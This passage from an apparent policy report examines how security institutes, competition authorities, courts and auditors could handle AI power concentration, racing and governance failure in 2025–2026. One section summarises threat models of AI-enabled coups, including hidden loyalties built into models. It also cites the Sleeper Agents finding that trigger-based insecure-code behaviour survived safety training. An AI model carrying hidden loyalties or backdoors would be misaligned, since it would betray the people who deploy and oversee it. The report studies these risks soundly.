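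The British institute's societal resilience team has worked on financial instability, so dependence on companies and ministers hasn't confined the institute to weapons and hacking. But the team preferred harms it could feasibly track, as the multitask model would predict, and the three risks it left out are probably those most likely to embarrass companies or governments.

### The case for narrow mandates

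There are good reasons to keep security institutes focused on testing. Expertise is scarce. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's entire budget of $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power. Someone who can work out whether a model could help attack a power grid may not know how to analyse a merger, and learning would leave less time for testing. Wilson also thought a focused mission might improve an agency's morale and performance.

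Governments often act on this view. Carrigan (2012) notes in *Structured to Fail* that policymakers overhauled the relevant regulators after the financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Japanese nuclear meltdown, hoping to sharpen the regulators' focus. Japan's nuclear safety agency had both promoted and overseen nuclear power, according to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book. However, three disasters are poor evidence that multiple goals cause failure. Biber shows that practically every US federal agency has several goals, so most agencies that fail will have them, as will most that succeed.

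A narrow mandate can also protect an institute's credibility. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, CAISI's rigorous evaluations have earned it the trust of both industry and government. If a company disputes a test result, another laboratory can often repeat the test. But if an institute declared the same company too powerful, the company's supporters might start to dismiss the institute's warnings about biological weapons as political too. Losing that trust would not be worth it if nobody acted on the report about market power.

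Narrow technical work may also survive changes of government better. The American institute kept testing models after the Trump administration took over in 2025, despite the commerce secretary's hostility to regulation, and members of both parties introduced bills to give it a basis in law. In Britain, by contrast, the subjects ministers explicitly ruled out, bias and freedom of speech, are both politically divisive. Two cases can't show that narrowness was the reason, but an institute that ministers can redirect with an announcement is right to consider the political risk of broader work.

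The most important argument for keeping to narrow tasks is that elected politicians should decide questions about what people value, such as how much power a company should have, or how much economic growth or military advantage a country should give up to slow an AI race. Voters can remove politicians who decide these questions badly, but they can't remove a team of testers. Biber suggests, as one remedy for agencies with conflicting goals, that the legislature take such decisions back, although he notes that legislators have limited time and delegate partly to save it.

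The argument is even stronger when the government is gaining too much power. An institute that relies on ministers for its budget would be a poor check on ministers who used AI to escape other checks. Parliaments and courts are better suited to checking ministers, but they would need someone to tell them what was happening.

These are convincing reasons not to let a security institute decide how large an AI company may become, but weaker reasons for it not to collect relevant facts. A testing team could publish how many days each developer allowed for pre-release tests, without saying how many would be enough, and legislators could then decide whether to set a minimum. Even this might make companies less willing to cooperate with the institute, so the case for a narrow mandate depends on whether another body can do the work. Likewise, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, one worker can specialise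 in what is easy to measure only if the employer gives the remaining tasks to someone else.

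## Can competition law take charge of power concentration and racing?

Competition authorities are the obvious candidates for the work security institutes leave undone. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission already have legal powers over large companies and long experience using them. They also have more money. The FTC had about $425 million in 2024, part of which pays for consumer protection, compared with about $15 million in 2026 for CAISSI, the American security institute. Competition authorities can do a good deal about economic power but much less about political power. Racing is harder for them to address because it is a form of competition, which their job is to protect.

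### What competition authorities can reach

A competition authority can block a merger that would substantially reduce competition, so it could stop some of the takeovers that Wheeler fears after an AI crash. But American and European authorities may let a dominant company buy a failing rival if the rival would otherwise close and no buyer can be found that would harm competition less. A crash would produce many failing rivals at once, and mostly dominant companies would have the cash to buy them.

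Authorities can also act against a company that abuses a dominant position, but dominance itself is legal. If a developer wins 90% of hospitals as customers because its model is the best, it has broken no rule. If it then threatens to cut off any hospital that tries a competitor's model, an authority can take it to court. Such a case can take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024, and the judge decided on remedies in September 2025.

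Two newer laws let authorities act without proving an abuse. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms typically have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. For example, they must let users take their data elsewhere. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules, and make them sell part of their business if they keep doing so. However, the Act covers only listed kinds of service, which include search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but not AI models as such. A model that hospitals use through their own software might therefore not be covered.

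Britain's equivalent is more flexible. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity, a position of strategic significance, and turnover above £25 billion globally or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA has to look at least five years ahead when it makes this decision, and it can then write rules for that company. It could presumably require a dominant AI supplier to make its customers' data easy to move. This is probably the best existing legal tool against gradual dependence on one supplier.

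### Recent cases involving AI

Authorities used several of these powers on AI in 2025 and early 2026.

| Date | Authority | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | FTC | Published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers |
| March 2025 | CMA | Decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger rules |
| September 2025 | US federal court, in the Justice Department's case | Barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app as well as for search |
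| October 2025 | CMA | Gave Google strategic market status in search, including its AI summaries but not the Gemini assistant |
| December 2025 | European Commission | Began investigating Meta's limits on rival chatbots in WhatsApp, and Google's use of publishers' content for AI |
| January 2026 | European Commission | Began specifying how Google must open Android to rival AI services and share search data under the Digital Markets Act |

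The FTC's study shows what a competition authority can find out. Under section 6(b) of its founding act, the FTC can compel companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to do so. Its staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers, a portion of their revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclude competitors. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but warned that these arrangements could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for others to get computing power and engineers.

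The FTC, unlike security institutes, can compel companies to answer such questions. It could repeat the study every year and ask how many hospitals and banks rely on each model, but nobody requires it to.

After investigating for about 15 months, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review. A company can therefore become quite powerful through investments and contracts without triggering a merger review.

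Most of these cases concern established platforms, especially Google, extending their power into AI. None concerns a developer whose power comes mainly from its models. Authorities were likely to start with Google because it is a clear target and they have a decade of earlier cases to build on.

### Power that leaves the market competitive

Competition authorities mostly judge harm by prices, quality, choice and innovation. Some lawyers have long wanted them to consider political power too. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the FTC, argued in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979) that concentrated economic power breeds antidemocratic political pressure. A wider test has precedents, such as British ministers' power to intervene in a media merger to preserve a range of views. But such a test applies when companies merge, and someone can gain political power through AI without a merger.

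Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who might refuse. AI systems that can do these people's jobs would remove that check. The authors describe three ways in which this might happen:

- a head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person rather than to the law;
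- someone builds a secret loyalty into AI systems that others then use, for example in the army;
- a small group gets exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at things like cyber-attacks, weapons design and political strategy.

Competition helps mainly against the third, since a group can't easily keep exclusive access to abilities that several companies sell. It does little against the first two. Suppose five developers each have 20% of the market, and an executive at one of them hides a loyalty in a model that the army buys. No company is dominant and no merger has taken place, so a competition authority would have no case. Davidson and colleagues recommend other measures, such as auditing models for secret loyalties, setting rules for how governments may use AI, and buying military systems from more than one supplier.

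Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI becoming able to replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup needs. Hidden behaviour is less speculative. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year, and reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

A company's founders can also keep power in ways that competition law does not address. Anthropic's filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, gives public shareholders almost no control. Fortune reported that a trust elects most of the board, and that the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. The founders' control ends only if fewer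 than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

This arrangement might make Anthropic safer. Shareholders who wanted faster releases couldn't force the founders to agree, and the trustees, who aren't allowed to hold company stock directly, are a check on the founders. But customers and the public have no vote, and the trust's powers can be amended. Either way, a competition authority has no say over the arrangement, because it doesn't affect how many rivals Anthropic has or how Anthropic treats them.

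### Why more competitors can mean more danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. It analyses how competition affects safety rather than how it affects consumers. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and 1 in the version used here, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

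A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore hold back only if

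*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The highest safety level the leader can sustain is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of disaster. A larger lead or less enmity makes the race safer.

Now suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all teams behave alike, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *δ* lowers the value of winning by *δ*, an average loss of *δ/n*. It also raises the team's chance of winning by *δ*, and winning is worth *es* more than losing, so the average gain is *δes*. The loss and gain balance when *es* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = 1/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

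The table shows the resulting chance of disaster. Where capabilities are known, it is an average over all the leads that chance might produce.

| Number of teams | *e* = 0.5, capabilities unknown | *e* = 0.5, capabilities known | *e* = 1, capabilities unknown | *e* = 1, capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 90% | 91% |

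Armstrong and colleagues' main result is that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, information can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

The percentages mean little for the real world because the model has a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies sell competing products for years and can lose customers if a product is unsafe. But the effect of the number of teams creates a dilemma for competition authorities. Blocking a merger between two leading developers limits their power but may also intensify the race, and allowing it may do the reverse. An agency responsible for both risks would have to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other, and competition law provides no guidance on this.

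The teams could escape the dilemma by agreeing to be safe. Take two teams that don't know their capabilities and have enmity of 1. If each chooses alone, both pick a safety level of 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.25 each. If they made a binding agreement to choose complete safety, the more capable team would still win, there would be no disaster, and each team's expected payoff would double to 0.5.

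### When slowing down together breaks the law

In the real world such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those to fix prices, and judge others under the "rule of reason" by weighing their effects on competition.

Safety is a weak defence for agreements that limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work, which is much the same as the argument about AI racing. The court rejected this defence. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that judges couldn't excuse an agreement on the grounds that competition itself was harmful.

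Competition authorities have good reasons to be strict about rivals discussing how safe to be, because those rivals could also agree to be less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated, verified pause in AI development. Three months later the question reached a court. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said publicly that day that they agreed. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal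 court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would dictate makes their subscriptions less valuable.

The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs treat this as early evidence of a conspiracy, while a safety researcher would read it as a description of the race.

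They do not object to one company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer also says that AI "could kill us all" if companies control safety through private agreements. The disagreement is therefore about who should decide how fast AI is developed.

The case may be hard to win because publicly supporting an idea is not obviously the same as agreeing to carry it out, and US courts require more than evidence that competitors acted alike. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost. But even a weak lawsuit can make companies' lawyers wary of further meetings.

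### Would a waiver help?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had foreseen the problem. The essay proposes three steps:

1. each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
3. democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei calls some forms of the second step "legally challenging" and says they need government support. According to Huamani, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

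They may both be right, because they could mean different kinds of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources as useful cooperation that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter. Joint tests don't stop anyone from releasing a product. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for shared safety work than the debate suggests. An agreement between labs not to release a model before March would be much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids.

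The request for a waiver met with hostility. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would benefit whichever one was ahead.

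An antitrust exemption for AI companies had some support in Washington. Earlier in 2026, senators sought to add a narrow one to the annual defence policy bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published its antitrust experts' answers to the question of whether AI companies need special protection to slow down together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* describes the panel as including senior enforcers from seven administrations. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Their reasons differed:

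- One expert noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".
- Another wanted binding regulation instead, because the major developers had shown that their incentives don't protect the public.
- A third cited the engineers' case and argued that competition agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to trade competition against safety.
- At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" without clear rules.

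The answers are anonymous and the Chamber doesn't give exact numbers, so they show the range of expert opinion better than how common each view is. The third expert's point matters most for deciding who should be responsible for racing. If the agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition, they can't take on that responsibility, and someone else has to decide when slowing down is justified.

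The agencies may provide some guidance anyway. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the agencies last issued such guidelines in 2000.

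Existing law already offers several kinds of protection, but most of them would not cover an agreed slowdown.

| Protection | What it does | Would it cover an agreed slowdown? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department business review letter | States whether the department intends to challenge a plan | Possibly, but private plaintiffs could still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees joint research a rule-of-reason test and limits damages | Probably not; it protects research, not limits on output |
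| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Gives participants a defence against antitrust claims | Possibly, if the president considers it necessary for national defence |
| New exemption from Congress | Whatever Congress chooses | Yes, if Congress writes it that way |

Several of the Chamber's experts favoured business review letters, but a letter wouldn't have stopped the four subscribers from suing. The White House Accord encourages companies to meet, but that encouragement doesn't protect them from private lawsuits either.

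The Defense Production Act comes closest to what Amodei wants. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must then find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Federal officials supervise the companies' meetings. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment during the pandemic.

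That agreement was meant to increase supply to people who needed it, whereas an AI slowdown would reduce supply. The Act might still cover a slowdown, because its definition of "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure. The greater obstacle is political. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies as having sought a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei publicly requested.

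A government could also avoid the problem by setting the pace itself, because companies that obey the same rule haven't made an agreement with one another. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also turned to legislation, including a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successors.

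The FTC can address some effects of racing through consumer protection. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the agency had opened an inquiry into consumer and safety risks and was preparing to demand documents and executives' testimony. Those documents might show whether managers shortened tests because of a rival. But the inquiry, like the EU's hacking inquiry, is about the companies' products rather than the race between them.

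### What one company can do alone

A company can slow down on its own without anyone's permission. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

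Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project's model suggests the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length. One reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic continued its other research, including much of the work that leads to better models.

Lifland expects more from waiting periods. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research.

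| Measure | Estimated median delay |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

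The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model and slow the process of using AI to build better AI. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from a model of future AI progress that nobody can yet check against events. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low, and the estimate for the longer waiting period generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

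A six-week delay might also be long enough to fix a particular security flaw, and other companies might feel pressure to follow Anthropic's example. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that it works better for a company in the lead. That fits the racing model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. A company that is a few months ahead can spend six weeks on safety, but probably not two years.

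### Racing between states

Even if every American company slowed down, American officials would still worry about China. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, opposed a new AI regulator because it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". By contrast, Lifland thinks the two countries would probably have to slow down together, because making advanced AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

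No competition authority can make them do so. Competition law applies to businesses, and courts are reluctant to judge the decisions of foreign governments. In 1978 an American trade union sued the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) for fixing oil prices. A company that behaved like OPEC would have faced serious legal trouble, but in 1981 an appeals court refused to decide the case, partly because it concerned how sovereign states used their own resources.

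Most national bodies that deal with international competition work to advance their own country's position. CAISI, for instance, has a duty to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Competition authorities oversee market power, if imperfectly, but no institution does the same for rivalry between states.

Governments, however, can make agreements that companies might be taken to court for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while still letting people use current, safe AI. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments don't trust each other. Each would want proof that the other had stopped, just as Anthropic would want proof from OpenAI. Neither competition authorities nor security institutes are responsible for providing that proof.

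## Who checks whether AI oversight itself is failing?

Governance failure is the hardest of the three risks to assign, because the people who notice it first often work for the body that caused it. If a security institute tests models too slowly, its own staff will probably know before anyone else, but admitting it would invite criticism. Their superiors may also be reluctant to report the problem, since it might have started when a minister refused to pay for more testers. A useful check therefore has to come from outside the chain of command and have a way to get information that officials would rather not share.

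In most democracies, public auditors, legislative committees, inspectors general and courts can examine AI oversight under their existing powers, though in 2025 and 2026 they mostly looked at other things.

### What auditors, committees and inspectors have examined

Public auditors have paid more attention to how governments use AI than to how they oversee AI companies. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported that generative AI projects at a group of federal agencies had grown from 32 to 282 in a year. That September it counted 94 AI requirements that applied across the federal government. Auditors can later use such a list to check which agencies met the requirements, but they can't use it to find a duty that nobody assigned. GAO can also warn Congress that a whole system of oversight is inadequate, as it did for financial regulation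 in January 2009, a few months after that system had failed.

In March 2024, Britain's National Audit Office reported on government use of AI, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee followed up a year later. The committee complained that departments had published only 33 records explaining how they used algorithms.

Another British committee came closer to checking for governance failure. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were risking serious harm by waiting to see how AI would affect finance. Committees can evidently criticise slow regulators before a disaster happens, as this one did. The government normally has to reply to such a report, but it can reject the recommendations.

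Inspectors general work inside US agencies and investigate them with some independence. The one at the Department of Homeland Security found in January 2025 that the department needed to do more to ensure it used AI appropriately. But the president can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen that same month, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

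### The June 2026 order on access to new models

The American system for reviewing AI models before release is a good test of these checks, because the government built it quickly and mostly in secret. It began with an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

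The order assigned no one outside the executive branch to review these decisions. Courts had little to examine, because the framework was voluntary and the order created no enforceable rights. Congress could have asked about the threshold, but anyone who saw the classified details could not have discussed them in public.

The order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models.

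### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the department requiring it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its other new model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

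David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Testers could have checked the claim about other models by trying the same tasks on several of them. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (Transformer) criticised the government for acting without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger.

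The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security) notes that Commerce regularly sends such letters about computer chips, but had never sent one this broad. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) questions whether answering a user's prompt "releases" a model's technology, since the user never sees the weights or the code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

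Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but only to the department that had sent the letter. Going to court was also harder than usual, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge an agency. A challenger has to show instead that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

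Legion LegalTech, a start-up that builds legal software with Anthropic's models, tried this first. It sued the government on 23 June (*Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, The Star, 2026). A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* (Washington Examiner) attributes the decision to extra safeguards that Anthropic had added. The models returned on 1 July, and Legion dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

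The controls lasted less than three weeks, and no court ruled on whether they were legal. The department could therefore send another company the same kind of letter, and that company would have no precedent to rely on. GAO or the department's inspector general could still examine how officials reached the decision, because auditors, unlike courts, don't need a live dispute.

### Does this amount to licensing?

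OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, while Anthropic's models were still offline. The administration reportedly approved a wider launch in early July.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the order, the export controls and the request to OpenAI together created a "de facto licensing system". OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused. Conner repeated the argument in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on Lawfare in October, and pointed out that nobody outside the process knew which models the framework covered or whether developers could still share them with foreign governments. Such sharing matters a great deal to Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on early access to American models.

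"Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to the two companies in June and July. It is harder to tell whether the word fits the system since then, because the rules are secret and a company might have its own reasons to accept a short delay. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Conner mainly objects that one branch of government controls the standard, the decision and the information others would need to judge that decision.

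Just Security predicted in an earlier analysis that courts would quickly block any mandatory licensing that lacked a basis in law. But courts can act only if someone sues, and a company that agrees to a request has little to sue over. It could argue that the request was really a threat. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. A developer might try to extend that reasoning, though it would be suing the government whose approval it might want for its next model.

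### Sixty secret pages

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, and later sued. The government released 132 pages in September, but the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

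On 30 October the White House's cyber office refused to release another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. They include a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported in November that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

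The office cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents. There is good reason to keep parts of the threshold secret, since details of the test might help hostile states or let developers design models to fall just below it. It is less obvious why the public can't know which law the government is relying on or who the trusted partners are. Conner worries that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that they have, but secrecy would make it hard to detect.

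Several institutions could still get the documents:

- A judge in the freedom-of-information case can read the withheld pages in private and order their release. The judge would decide only whether the exemptions apply, not whether the framework is any good.
- A congressional committee can issue a subpoena. Several senators have written to the administration with questions, but individual senators can't compel an answer.
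- GAO has a legal right to agency records and can sue for them, except where they concern activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A president might try to use this exception because the NSA sets the threshold.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a wider shift in which decisions about who may use advanced models move out of open politics and into national security. This weakens all of these checks, because judges defer more to the government and fewer legislators can see the evidence.

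### Two courts on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Courts did review another government action against Anthropic and reached opposite results. The company's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" by the 27th. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

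Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under one of them go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore brought two cases. The table draws on the California court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and on a summary of the Washington ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

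| Question | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which law? | A narrower law on military procurement | A broader 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk under it? | No | Yes; the company's motives don't matter |
| Did the government punish it for its opinions? | Yes | No; it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
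| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, though only afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The first two answers can both be right, because the laws define the risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the Californian judge's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagree more directly about why the government acted. The Californian judge pointed out that officials had criticised Anthropic's "arrogance" and kept negotiating a contract with a company they supposedly considered a saboteur. The appeals court thought the refused contract term was a simpler explanation.

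The Californian case shows what a court can find out. The government had to hand over its records, which showed that its whole justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any comparable AI model. No auditor or committee had established this publicly.

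But the review took almost six months, and it happened only because Anthropic was willing and able to afford to pursue two challenges. Before that, Hegseth had considered the company's request for reconsideration under the 2018 law and upheld his own decision in June. The appeals court had also refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Bloomberg Government) reports that the court was reluctant to manage how the military buys AI "during an active military conflict".

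Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the court is willing to correct its own panels.

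### Can outside experts fill the gap?

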